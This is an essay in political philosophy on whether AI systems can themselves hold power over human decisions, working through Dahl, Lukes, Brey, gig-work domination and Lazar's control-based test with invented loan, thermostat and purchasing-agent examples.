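# Artificial Power and Artificial Morality: Can an AI System Hold Power over Human Decisions?

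## What it means to have power over someone's decisions

Artificial power is power over people that an artificial system itself holds, rather than power that people hold through it. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists. The question now has practical importance because banks, courts, governments and technology companies use computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, a visa or medical care, who stays in jail before trial, and which posts people see online. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives that name to such systems, through which someone exercises power over the rest of us by largely determining what we can know, what we can have and which options we face.

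A related subject is artificial morality, which covers both the project of building machines that act on moral considerations and the question whether machines can be moral agents, meaning beings that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, AI aims at machines with the features central to how humans see themselves, such as feeling and thinking, and artificial morality adds conscience to that list. Someone can contribute to the project in a small way without believing that machines are moral agents. For example, an engineer who makes a lending system ignore applicants' religion need not think the system deserves blame when it goes wrong. Power and morality both bear on who should answer for a harmful decision. If a system holds power of its own, a moral assessment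 that looks only at the people around it may leave something out.

The phrase "artificial power" already has other uses. In *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) use it to mean the power of the companies that build and sell AI. The title reflects their view that the industry's leaders have used AI, both as a marketing term and as a set of automation technologies, to entrench their own power, and that this power is inflated and open to disruption. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, describing his book *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), writes of "not only artificial intelligence but also artificial power" to make the point that technology is political by nature. He also titled a 2025 book chapter *Artificial Power*. One can accept that AI firms are too powerful, or that AI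 is political, without believing that any machine holds power. Brennan and colleagues regard questions about single systems as a distraction from the firms, and they read more than a decade of evidence as showing that automated decision-making concentrates power among those who deploy it.

### Power to and power over

In its broadest sense, power is the capacity of something to produce effects. The political theorist Steven Lukes starts with this sense in a 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published, and gives horse power and electric power as examples. Social and political theorists need a narrower concept, and they usually begin by distinguishing "power to" from "power over".

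"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, even if no one is subject to it. A bank gains this kind of power when it buys a system that can score ten thousand loan applications in an hour. "Power over" is A's capacity to affect B's choices, options, beliefs or interests, whether or not A uses it. Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, treats "power over" as a special case of "power to", since it is the ability to determine what happens to someone. Lukes adds "power with", the power of people who act together for a shared result.

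AI affects both, but power over others raises the harder questions. Lazar thinks new abilities to get things done mostly need to be distributed fairly, which theories of distributive justice already address, whereas a relation in which one party can shape another's life needs its own account. Such power is not bad in itself. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

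### Dahl's definition and measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Much of the later discussion starts from this definition. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, even though they keep to the right, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who sends all traffic left at an intersection where most of it usually goes straight does have power over the drivers.

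Dahl then turned the idea into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x when A performs some act w, and p₂ the probability that B does x when A does not perform it. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to x and by means of w, is

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w) = p₁ − p₂

where M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. His own illustration is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance where it was, M is 0. If a threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

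Now take an invented case. A loan officer at a bank, working unaided, rejects applicants of a certain kind 30% of the time. The bank gives her a scoring system, and when the system returns "reject" for an applicant of that kind, she rejects 85% of the time. With the "reject" output as w and her rejection as x,

M = 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55

On the simplest reading, of a hundred such applicants the system marks for rejection, she would have turned down thirty anyway, turns down fifty-five more because of the output, and approves loans for the other fifteen despite it.

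The subtraction means little unless the applicants are alike in both conditions. If the system returns "reject" mainly for the weakest applicants, the officer will reject many of them even if she never looks at the screen. Dahl guards against this by assuming that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings has changed, and the loan example needs the same assumption. He also requires that A and B have some connection and that A's act come before B's response. He illustrates the second requirement with a company whose president announces policies that everyone promptly obeys, though each policy turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. Similarly, if the loan officer types in her own impression of the applicant and the system uses it to compute the score, some of the system's apparent power over her comes from her own opinion.

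M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would otherwise never do. When M is 0, A's act makes no difference, and A has no power over B in that respect. Dahl calls values below 0 negative power, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, or an officer so suspicious of the software that she approves the people it marks for rejection. A's intentions do not affect M.

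M alone is not enough to compare two power holders. In Dahl's example, he can get nearly all of ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the local police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He sees no valid way to say who has more power, because there is no common scale for the change in probability, the number of people and the range of things they do. So a branch manager whose word moves one officer by 0.9 is not simply more powerful than a scoring system that moves officers in four hundred branches by 0.55. Lazar likewise considers the degree of power, its scope within a person's life, and its concentration, meaning how many people one party has power over. Very small effects on many people can add up to a large one. Someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent may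 decide the election.

A rockfall that closes one lane of a road also changes what drivers do, so the subtraction would give it a high value. Yet hardly anyone would say the rocks have power over drivers in the sense political theorists study. Dahl excluded such cases by stipulating that the parties must be human beings or groups, offices, governments and other human aggregates. He also deliberately left aside the relation between power and cause, which he expected to lead into unsolved problems. These choices matter for AI because the 0.55 measures only how far the "reject" output moves the officer. Calculating M can't settle whether the power belongs to the system that produces the output or to the bank that installed it, because that depends on what sort of thing can hold power.

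### The officer and the applicant

In Dahl's formula, x is something that B does, so the 0.55 measures power over the officer. The applicant's chance of a refusal goes up by the same 55 points, but he does nothing in the example except wait for an answer.

Brey distinguishes behavioural control power, which is control over what someone does, from situational control power, which is control over other aspects of a person, such as health, resources or physical location. If A wants B out of an area, A can threaten B until B walks away, which is behavioural control, or have guards carry B out, which is situational control. The loan officer is the decision-maker, the person whose decision the system influences, and the power over her is behavioural. The applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision is about, and the power over him is situational. The system can also affect the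 applicant's behaviour, since an applicant who finds out what lowers a score may put off changing jobs to protect it. But the two kinds of power call for different remedies. A right to override the score lets the officer decide against it, but helps the applicant only if the officer chooses to use it.

Brey defines "power over" strictly. He calls it influence when someone makes an act more likely without determining it, and he classes influence as a form of "power to", though he grants that it gradually shades into control. By that standard, an officer who still approves fifteen of every hundred marked applicants is being influenced. The applicant faces something closer to control, because a refusal settles whether he gets the money. Dahl uses power, influence, control and authority interchangeably for convenience. This broader usage is more useful for AI, since a system that shifts probabilities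 for very many people can matter more than one that fully determines the conduct of a few, but it should not hide how much weaker a nudge is than a command.

The number also does not show why the officer goes along with the score. Brey, adapting definitions from the political theorist Brian Fay, distinguishes several ways of getting someone to act:

- Coercion works by a threat of deprivation. The officer follows the score because the bank docks her bonus for overrides.
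- Manipulation depends on B's not knowing what A is doing, or why. The officer follows the score unaware that the bank has tuned it to cut lending in certain districts.
- Persuasion gets B to accept the act as reasonable. She has found the score to be right more often than she is.
- Authority rests on B's accepting A's right to require the act. She thinks that under the bank's rules the decision is no longer hers.

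Most people would judge the four cases quite differently, even though all four officers could have an M of 0.55. Even the last officer may be mistaken, since accepting that someone has a right to direct you does not show that they have it. Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them reason to comply, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a well-known test for it.

### Holding power without using it

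People can hold power that they never use. As Bales defines it, power over others requires only the ability to control what they do. Republican political theorists base their idea of freedom on this point. They argue that someone whose kindly master never interferes is still dominated, because he is subject to a power of interference that he does not control. Dahl's measure can also describe unused power. The 0.55 is about how the officer would respond to a "reject", and it still holds on a day when the system is down, although a researcher could estimate it only from days when the system was running.

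There is less agreement about what it takes to exercise power. Brey holds that the exercise of power is always intentional. He gives the example of a servant who cooks a fine dinner to win his landlord's favour, though the landlord never had such a dinner in mind. Brey argues that the landlord has power over the servant but has not exercised it here. He calls this "a mere matter of definition", and the definition matters little in his own setting, where all the agents are human individuals or groups, but it matters a great deal for AI. If exercising power requires intention, and a scoring system has no intentions, then the system can never exercise power, however many officers follow it. If Dahl is right to leave intention out, the system's lack of intentions does not rule out its exercising power.

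### Power that does not show

In Dahl's examples, where a police officer redirects traffic and a threat gets Jones to read the book, it is clear who got their way. Lukes objected in 1974 that this is only the most visible part of power. He proposed viewing power in three dimensions, and still defends this view in the Circus Bazaar preface.

The first dimension is open conflict, where the test of power is who prevails. It includes both coercing someone with threats and winning a vote under agreed rules. At the bank, the officer wants to lend to a baker with an irregular income, the system returns "reject", and she defers to it.

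The second is control of the agenda, the power to decide which matters come up for decision at all. This power can keep some grievances from ever becoming open disputes. Lazar notes that companies such as Meta and TikTok use algorithms to decide whose speech spreads. If a ranking system keeps tenants' complaints about a large landlord out of most people's feeds, the tenants may lose without the city council ever debating the matter or voting on it.

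The third is the shaping of beliefs and desires. People may come to want what others would like them to want, and then comply willingly, or appear to. Suppose the loan officer works with the scoring system for ten years and comes to see applicants as the system classes them. She now rejects the same kind of applicant 85% of the time even without the score. Dahl's measure would now give 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, so the system appears to have no power over her when it has changed her most. To recover the 0.55, a researcher would have to compare her with her earlier self, or with similar officers who never used the system. Bales mentions the same possibility on a much larger scale, with AI systems indirectly influencing the direction of civilisation by shaping what people prefer and believe.

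This last kind of power is also the easiest to allege without proof. Lukes concedes that evidence of it is especially hard for social scientists to find, and that the search can end in unsupported accusations and even conspiracy theories. If the officer's judgement drifts over ten years, the cause might be the scoring system, a recession, or a new head of lending.

The AI examples extend Lukes's scheme further than he does. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, remarking only that it favours those with the expertise to use it. He attributes social power only to agents, individual or collective, and not to impersonal structures or to "machines or algorithms". Not everyone accepts that restriction. When the loan office's system returns "reject" and the officer turns down an applicant she would otherwise have approved, the dispute is over who or what has power over her and the applicant.

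One view is that the power belongs to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system, and that the system is their instrument. Lazar and others hold instead that a system can have power itself, at least when it substantially affects people and nobody can direct, correct or stop it in time to matter. A third view is that the power lies in the social structures that connect the bank, officer, software and applicant, and has no single holder.

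## The view that power stays with the people behind the system

Defenders of this view accept that the scoring system changes what the loan officer does, but they hold that the bank has the power over her and uses the system to exercise it. Two classic definitions of power support them. The sociologist Max Weber, as Brey reports, defined power as the capability to carry out one's own will in a social relationship, even against resistance. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined it as the production of intended effects. Both definitions require someone who wants something. The bank wants fewer bad loans, and it can get them even when an officer would rather lend. Hardly anyone thinks an ordinary scoring program wants anything, so by either definition its "reject" can only carry out someone else's will.

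Requiring intention can exclude too much, though. Suppose the system turns down most applicants who have recently moved house, and nobody at the bank wanted this or knew about it. If power means only producing intended effects, then nobody, not even the bank, had power over those applicants in this respect. Brey avoids this result because he requires intention only for exercising power, so the bank can still have power over people whose refusals it never planned. Defenders need that allowance, because otherwise their view would excuse owners for much of what goes wrong with automated decisions.

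### Where a computer's purposes come from

Definitions alone will not persuade anyone who prefers Dahl's definition, which leaves out intention. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives a reason to think that the purposes in a computer system always come from people. Her subject is moral agency, but her argument is directly relevant to power.

She starts with the conditions that philosophers usually set for behaviour to count as an action. The agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Those states must cause the agent to do something outwardly, and this must have an effect in the world on someone whom it can help or harm. She thinks computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. For example, changes inside the scoring system put "reject" on the officer's screen, and an applicant goes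 without a loan.

Even if some states of a computer counted as mental, Johnson argues, the intending to act would still be missing. She imagines John and Jack, who each have a gun within reach and have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Only John shoots, because he formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. Some computer systems are unpredictable too, but she says we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. Her argument is weak here, because not knowing whether machines could have such freedom does not support her conclusion that they never can.

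Her account of where a machine's purposes come from does not depend on that conclusion. Johnson thinks computer systems have a kind of intentionality, the philosophical term for being directed at something. A search engine is directed at turning typed words into a list of results, but its designers set it up that way, and it does nothing until a user types. She therefore treats designer, system and user as three parts of one action, in which the system works like a prosthetic. In a note, she writes that the system extends the user's power, meaning what the user is able to do, and that it exists only because of the designer's power.

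One of Johnson's examples is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the soldiers who laid it nor its designers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under pressure. Another example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns from each attempt how to break in more efficiently. In time its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this makes no essential difference, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. Courtenage (2023) argues similarly in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that intelligent machines may choose what to do, but their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires on which they base those choices. This description fits a program better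 if engineers wrote out its rules than if it found its own patterns in millions of past loans.

Computers are still not neutral on this view. Johnson insists that a system's design has moral significance of its own and should be morally evaluated along with the conduct of designers and users. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and calls technologies "active mediators" of what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his view as a challenge to conventional ideas of responsibility. An instrument can change what its users notice and want without holding power. AI systems could therefore be instruments and still have large effects on the loan officer, including the slow change in how she sees applicants.

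### How technology distributes power among people

Brey's theory explains how power exercised through a device can still belong to a person. He begins with two agents, A and B, where A wants B to do something. Technology helps A exercise power over B if it gives A a new way to get B to do it, or makes an existing way cheaper, easier or more reliable.

He then distinguishes cases by where A is. A police officer who restrains a suspect with a baton exercises proximate power, because officer, suspect and baton are in the same place. Someone who locks a remote-controlled door from another building exercises distal power. Sometimes A sets up a device and leaves it to work alone, as a council does when it builds a speed bump. Brey calls this delegated power. A exercises it over B through a device T when A has configured T to do x, and an intended result is that B does y, which B would not otherwise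 have done. In the loan example, A is the bank, B the loan officer, T the scoring system, x the "reject" output and y her refusal. The bank need not monitor the decision or know who the applicant is.

Brey does speak of devices as having power, but he distinguishes intrinsic power from derived power. A speed bump has intrinsic power to slow cars, because hitting it at speed is unpleasant. A speed camera can only take photographs. Drivers slow down because they know that the police will use the photographs to fine them, so the camera's power to slow traffic is derived. The scoring system resembles the camera. A "reject" on a screen cannot physically stop anyone from lending. It affects the officer because the bank checks her overrides, and it affects the applicant because the bank has the money he needs.

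People can also use devices to influence others with rewards. Brey calls this seduction, and he counts it as an exercise of power only when the reward is scarce and important and the person offered it has few other ways to get it. An ordinary vending machine gives its owner no power over customers, but one in the middle of a desert that charges $100 for a bottle of water does. Two companies could therefore run identical bonus software and have very different amounts of power over their workers, depending on what other jobs the workers could get.

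Technology also changes how much power people have relative to one another, even when nobody is using a device to direct anyone. Brey takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, a mechanical tomato harvester introduced in California. It suited large farms best, so small farms lost ground even if they too became more efficient. Other machines make workers' skills less valuable and weaken their bargaining position with employers. Technology can also make people dependent on whoever supplies it. When piped water replaces a village well, the villagers come to rely on the waterworks company, although Brey says this becomes a power relation only if the company has the will and the means to exploit their dependence. Similarly, a bank that dismisses its experienced credit analysts may come to depend on the firm that supplies its scoring software. "The people behind the system" can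 thus be several parties with different interests, some of whom have power over the others.

### Delivery riders, drivers and patients

Many gig workers, who take short jobs through an app, already take orders from software. In the Resilience article *Gigification* (2025), the London food courier Shaf Hussain says he likes not having a "human boss", but he also says the companies control him.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that the bosses are still there. They study domination in the republican sense, and call it algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines how the dominating power operates, with no person needed to interpret its instructions or pass them on. Drawing on other researchers' studies of ride-hailing and food delivery firms such as Uber and Deliveroo, they look at three things that managers have long controlled:

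- Information. In one study, Uber drivers deciding whether to accept a trip could see the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip was worth taking.
- Tasks. Software adjusts pay from moment to moment to keep workers logged on and to get them to work when the company needs them. Workers can refuse, but the company has changed what refusing costs them.
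- Assessment. Customer ratings and acceptance rates help determine who gets better terms and who loses access to the app. Drivers in one study feared for their jobs if their rating fell below 4.7 out of 5.

Muldoon and Raekstad say that the company holds the power, with its owners and managers acting as a group. The company used to delegate its power to individual supervisors and now delegates it to a combination of software and human overseers. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that this increases the bosses' power. A human supervisor can watch only so many people and sometimes makes concessions, whereas a rider who wants to negotiate with an app often gets a template reply. Van Doorn (2024) writes in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* that most scholars of gig work also hold that the platform companies have the power and exert it through algorithmic management.

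Muldoon and Raekstad point to CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, to show that the technology need not dominate anyone. Its software matches couriers with orders and calculates routes, as conventional platforms' software does, but the couriers own and run the businesses. If the algorithms themselves caused domination, a change of owner would make no difference. But CoopCycle also wrote its own software, and Muldoon and Raekstad say that a co-operative has no need for the dynamic pricing and penalties that conventional platforms use. Both the owners and the software are different, so the example can't show how much each difference matters.

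Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers of AI systems used in places such as hospitals, courts and welfare offices dominate the people subject to those systems. People can hardly avoid these institutions, though they can sometimes avoid working for a delivery platform. Maas uses "developers" broadly, for managers and expert advisers as well as programmers, and often groups them with the organisations that deploy the systems. Her "end-users" include patients and loan applicants who may never use the software themselves.

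Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, she reasons that Y has power over X if X depends on Y's action to reach a goal. A patient who needs approval for treatment depends on whoever designed and deployed the system that ranks patients. Each programmer may have little power over the patient, because the relation holds between the whole group that shapes the system and the people the system affects.

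Maas identifies three ways in which this power becomes domination. Developers make decisions about the system that affect people who had little say in them. The technology is often opaque, which makes it hard to establish whose decision led to a harmful result and to hold that person to account. Surrounding legal and economic structures strengthen developers and leave end-users with few means to contest what happens to them. In an earlier paper, *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024), she writes that someone who does not get necessary healthcare may then be unable to find a job.

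Maas argues that better explanations would not be enough, because a dictator who explained exactly when, how and why he would interfere with his subjects would still be a dictator. She wants laws that give citizens a say that developers cannot ignore. She also accepts that domination comes in degrees. A loan applicant who can choose among several banks is less dependent than one who has only one, and someone who wants spare cash has less at stake than someone who needs a home.

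Her work supports the instrument view with some qualifications. She says that talk of technology as a dominating agent is "short-hand" for the system together with its social context. But few defenders of the instrument view would accept her claim, made in a footnote, that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because its states change depending on whom it interacts with.

### Who decided what at the bank

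In the loan office case, this view draws attention to the choices people made before the "reject", including which data to use. In Maas's own loan example, a bank turned down most past applicants from one postal code, and the system learns to reject new applicants from there. The people who chose to train it on those records could have left out the postal code or first checked whether the old refusals were fair.

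Someone also chose the threshold for rejection. Suppose the system estimates each applicant's chance of default and returns "reject" above 8%. If the bank raised the threshold to 10%, applicants between 8% and 10% would pass, though their estimates would not change. How much risk to accept is a business decision that the estimates don't determine.

The bank wrote the rule that tells officers what to do with the output. Suppose that when the officer's M was 0.55, the bank required a written justification for every override. It then drops the requirement, and she rejects 50% of the marked applicants rather than 85%. Her unaided rate is still 30%, so

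M = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

The software has not changed. On these invented figures, 0.35 of the original 0.55 depended on the bank's rule. The remaining 0.20 is harder to attribute. The officer may trust the score because the bank recommends it, which would again be the bank's influence, because she has seen it do well, or because she trusts computers in general. The exercise strongly supports the claim that the bank has power over her, but it does not show that the whole effect comes from the bank.

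### The charge that talk of machine power hides human power

There is also a practical argument for the instrument view. An applicant who is told that "the system" declined him has no one to argue with, and the managers who set the threshold stay out of sight. Philosophers and journalists who describe the system as the holder of power may help to hide those managers.

Muldoon and Raekstad see this happening in gig work, where automatic decisions make a familiar relation between boss and worker look like a neutral service. Workers often can't find out whether a person or a program made a decision about them. Uber has called its drivers "partners" and even customers of its software, which makes it sound less like an employer. Johnson makes the complaint more generally, arguing that when people discuss a computer apart from the human activities around it, they lose sight of those who built it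 and put it to use. Brennan and colleagues, who focus on the firms, would agree.

The danger is real, but it does not show that machines lack power, since a description can be convenient for owners and still be true. A system and its owners can also both have power over the same person, as a general and a lieutenant can over the same soldier. Airoldi (2023), in *Computational authority in platform society*, writes directly of the power that machine learning has over people, and quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought that nobody could understand domination through social relations alone. A bank could misuse this way of speaking, but a critic of the bank could also use it to ask why managers handed so much to a machine. The argument from gig work does not show whether it leads the public to blame owners less, which is an empirical question.

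### When nobody can foresee what the system will do

The main objection concerns systems that learn. Suppose the bank's system retrains every night on new repayment records, and after a year it begins to reject self-employed people who have recently changed banks. Nobody chose this pattern, and nobody at the bank has noticed it. These refusals do not clearly carry out anyone's will.

Brey's definition of delegated power does not clearly settle the case, because it requires an intended result. The bank intended its officers to turn down whomever the system marked, but it did not intend them to turn down these particular people. A defender of the view has to rely on the general intention, much as someone who signs a blank cheque has agreed to pay whatever amount another person writes in. Maas's point about opacity can also be used against the view. Opacity makes developers harder to hold to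 account, but developers who cannot work out why the system rejects someone will also find it harder to direct. The fact that the people subject to the system's power do not control it therefore does not show that anyone else does.

Defenders reply that deploying such a system is an exercise of power. Johnson says that designers and users who do not know exactly what a program will do are engaging in "risky behavior", and should be careful about what they release into the world. Muldoon and Raekstad consider a future in which management software needs little or no human involvement. They would still call this domination by the bosses, because the morally important fact is that the bosses choose to implement and sustain the system. The reply is strong in the loan example, because the bank could subject thousands of applicants to an unpredictable system and switch it off whenever it chooses,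 while no applicant could do anything comparable to the bank.

But the reply shows only that the bank had power over whether applicants would face the system, and that it may deserve blame for taking the risk. The view also requires that the bank have power over what the system does afterwards, which the reply does not show. Someone who lights a fire in a dry forest is responsible for the damage but does not control which houses burn. Johnson's premises make the difficulty worse. She accepts the usual principle that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, so when a harm was unforeseeable, she can blame designers and users for carelessness at most. Some philosophers say that such harms leave responsibility gaps.

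The point about continuing to sustain the system is stronger, but it depends on what philosophers call effective control, the ability of designers, deployers or users to direct, correct or stop a system in time to matter. Muldoon and Raekstad mention a case in which no one has it. A legislator sets up a regime of automata that dominates people, and dies soon afterwards. They accept that this is algorithmic domination, since the automata subject people to uncontrolled power, but they decline to say whether only agents can dominate. Their reply about bosses does not help here, because the choice to implement the system is in the past and no one is sustaining it. Nor does the dead legislator hold the power, because he can no longer carry out his will against resistance, as Weber's definition requires. If no living person can stop the automata either, a defender must say that people are subject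 to a power that nobody holds, or give up the claim that only people hold power. The reply does work for Uber and Deliveroo, whose managers can change a pay formula or withdraw an app, but only while they can still do so.

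## The view that an AI system can hold power itself

Lazar, unlike defenders of the instrument view, can say that the dead legislator's automata themselves hold the power.

He begins by comparing machines with people. If a system causes a change that would count as an exercise of power had a person caused it, then the system at least looks as if it has power. The look may be deceptive, because a system that only applies rules someone wrote beforehand may be a tool, and then the people who put it in place have the power. But Lazar thinks the system itself may be exercising power if its programming comes from its own learning, and if it works at a speed and scale that its designers and deployers can't effectively control. He puts the general test roughly. A very likely has power over B if:

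- A can make a substantial difference to B;
- A could do otherwise than it does; and
- no other agent effectively controls A.

These conditions do not include consciousness or moral understanding. Lazar says that the agency needed to exercise power is quite different from the agency needed to be a moral agent, and that a system can have the first without being sentient. As a rough analogy, a guard dog can keep a trespasser in a shed all night while its owner is abroad, and it could let him go, but hardly anyone would hold the dog morally responsible. Lazar does require A to be an agent of some kind, because he thinks only agents ultimately exercise power, but his rough test doesn't specify how much agency that takes.

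### Routes and measures of power

Lazar describes three ways one party exercises power over another. In his example, Alice wants Bob to give her his firm's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she affects his interests. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she changes his options, because he can no longer stay silent safely. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she tries to change his beliefs and desires.

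AI can serve all three purposes. Governments and companies use it to allocate housing, visas and loans, which affects people's interests. Software can remove an option, as when Meta put a four-foot boundary around users' avatars in its virtual world so that nobody could grope them. It can also create options, for instance by showing someone a job advertisement she would never have found otherwise. Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots influence what people believe by selecting what they see.

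Automation tends to increase all three of Lazar's measures of power: degree, scope and concentration. Degree depends partly on how reliably a penalty follows. Suppose a car lender imposes a $500 penalty on only one in five borrowers who miss a payment. The expected penalty for missing a payment is $100. If the lender installs software that penalizes every borrower who misses one, the expected penalty rises to $500. Scope grows as people rely on computers in more parts of their lives. Concentration grows because one system can work in many places at once. In Lazar's example, the chief executive of Northpointe could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another for COMPAS, the company's program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

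In that example a person has the power, as in most of Lazar's examples. He predicts that as people come to depend on vast, inscrutable models, power will concentrate more in the systems than in those who deploy them. Unlike in the takeover scenarios that Bales examines, no system would have to seize power, because people would have handed it over. Lazar's prediction depends on whether any system meets the three conditions, so a list of what firms do with AI can't support it.

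### From a thermostat to a purchasing agent

Suppose a landlord locks the thermostat of a block of flats at 14 degrees and goes abroad, where nobody can reach him. The thermostat affects the tenants substantially, leaving them cold for weeks, and nobody can control it in time to help. It still has no power over them, because it cannot do otherwise in any interesting sense. It turns the heating on below 14 degrees and off above, and that rule fully explains its behaviour. The landlord had power over the tenants and used it when he locked the thermostat.

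Suppose a tax office uses a program to calculate what people owe from bands the legislature enacted, and to collect arrears directly from their wages. The program has no more choice than the thermostat, but effective control is the condition that shows where the power lies. The legislature directed every result in advance when it fixed the bands. Amending them might take a year, which is too long for someone who can't pay this month's rent, but the delay doesn't give the program any power, because people who owe tax are still subject to what the legislature decided.

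The bank's loan system, which retrains every night on new repayment records, is a harder case. It substantially affects applicants, and nobody wrote its rule against self-employed people who have recently changed banks. But a system that learns can still be under human control. Whether the bank's managers hold the power depends on whether they have effective control, and that could differ between two banks running identical software. If the bank tests each night's version on past applications and holds back any version whose refusals have shifted, its managers can correct the system in time, and they keep the power. If nobody checks until the annual audit, applicants may spend a year under a rule that no one chose.

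Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether to accept her landlord's offer to settle a dispute, nobody at the company that makes the chatbot picks the answer. But the company does determine some of the same chatbot's other answers. When the chatbot refuses to produce a picture of a celebrity because the terms of service forbid it, Lazar says, the company is using the model to govern its users.

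It is unclear whether the chatbot's advice meets the condition of substantial effect. A tenant who also consults a lawyer may hardly be affected, while one who relies on the chatbot alone could lose her home. Experiments are needed to find out how often people follow such advice. Lazar's closing definition of power also requires that A can significantly affect B "but not vice versa". The tenant can argue with the chatbot or close the window, but she has almost no influence over how it will advise her neighbours.

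Finally, a firm might give an AI agent a budget and let it hire cleaners and sign contracts online. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) defines legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through their actions. The firm is the legal person here, so the contract is the firm's. But the software compares the prices and reviews of two small cleaning companies and chooses which one gets a year's work. Control decides this case too, and the crucial fact is when a manager can step in. The software is closer to an adviser if she has to approve each contract, but it has made the choice if contracts bind within seconds and she reads the log on Fridays.

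*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) recommends the common law of agency, the law on people who act on behalf of others, as a framework for such systems. The comparison is also useful for thinking about power, since a human purchasing clerk spends her employer's money under her employer's rules, yet suppliers still try to stay on good terms with her.

### Could a program do otherwise?

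An ordinary program, given the same stored data and the same input, produces the same output every time. A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each word by a random draw among likely candidates. But this randomness is not the ability Lazar needs. A roulette wheel could have stopped at another number, and nobody thinks it chose the number it stopped at. It is also not enough that a program would have responded differently to a different input, because the same is true of a thermostat.

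The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a better account. He argues that whether something has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. For example, a description M of the purchasing agent's goals and its information about the two cleaning companies' bids leaves out nearly everything happening in the circuits, so many exact machine states fit M. Some of these states lead the agent to choose the first company and others the second. Only one outcome is possible given the exact machine state, but both are possible given M alone. List thinks that what is possible given a description like M is what matters for choice, in people as well as machines, since human brains may be deterministic too.

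But any vague description creates possibilities of this kind. If we say only that the roulette wheel is spinning, many numbers are possible. List therefore adds that we should credit a system with choice only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than not doing so. He doesn't credit the thermostat, or even a chess computer, with choice, because we can explain both at least as well without mentioning it. He would credit a system with choice if it were so complex that no other kind of explanation was feasible.

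The purchasing agent is a good candidate on this test, because its behavior is easiest to predict from what it is trying to buy and what it has found out about the sellers. Chatbots are more doubtful candidates. List acknowledges the criticism that they give inconsistent answers to different users and may have no stable beliefs. He responds by citing Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of space and time that were robust to changes in the prompt's wording. This supports the claim that the models represent the world, but it doesn't show that they have desires.

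The loan system has the weakest claim of the three. Even if its workings are opaque, that doesn't mean it makes choices, and a statistician could probably explain its refusals better by pointing to patterns in the repayment records than by attributing aims to it. So a scoring system could escape the bank's control and still not meet Lazar's second condition. His view would then be no more help than the instrument view in identifying who holds the power.

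### Control that nobody uses

Control should count even when nobody uses it. Suppose the manager could cancel any contract within a day but never opens the log. If only exercised control counted, she could pass her power to the software by not looking. That would be strange, since a kindly master who never interferes still has power over his subjects. But control that is merely conceivable shouldn't count, because somebody could always in principle have cut the electricity, and then no machine would ever meet the third condition. People also need some way of finding out what a system is doing wrong to correct it in time to matter.

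What they control also matters. Suppose the agent signs 500 contracts a week and the manager has time to check 25 of them before they become binding. She could veto any of the 500 if she checked it, but 475 will go through unread. She can still cut the budget or shut the agent down. Dahl measured power with respect to a particular response x, and control should be measured the same way. The firm controls whether suppliers have to deal with the agent, while the agent may make the final decision about which of them gets the job.

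Even on this reading, the third condition may be too strong. In an example that Lazar does not discuss, a police officer guards a detainee while her sergeant watches by camera and can direct her by radio at any moment. The officer is under the sergeant's effective control, yet she has power over the detainee, since she can loosen his handcuffs or leave them tight. Part of her power comes from the discretion that the sergeant leaves her. But she would keep some even if the sergeant dictated every step because, unlike the handcuffs, she could disobey.

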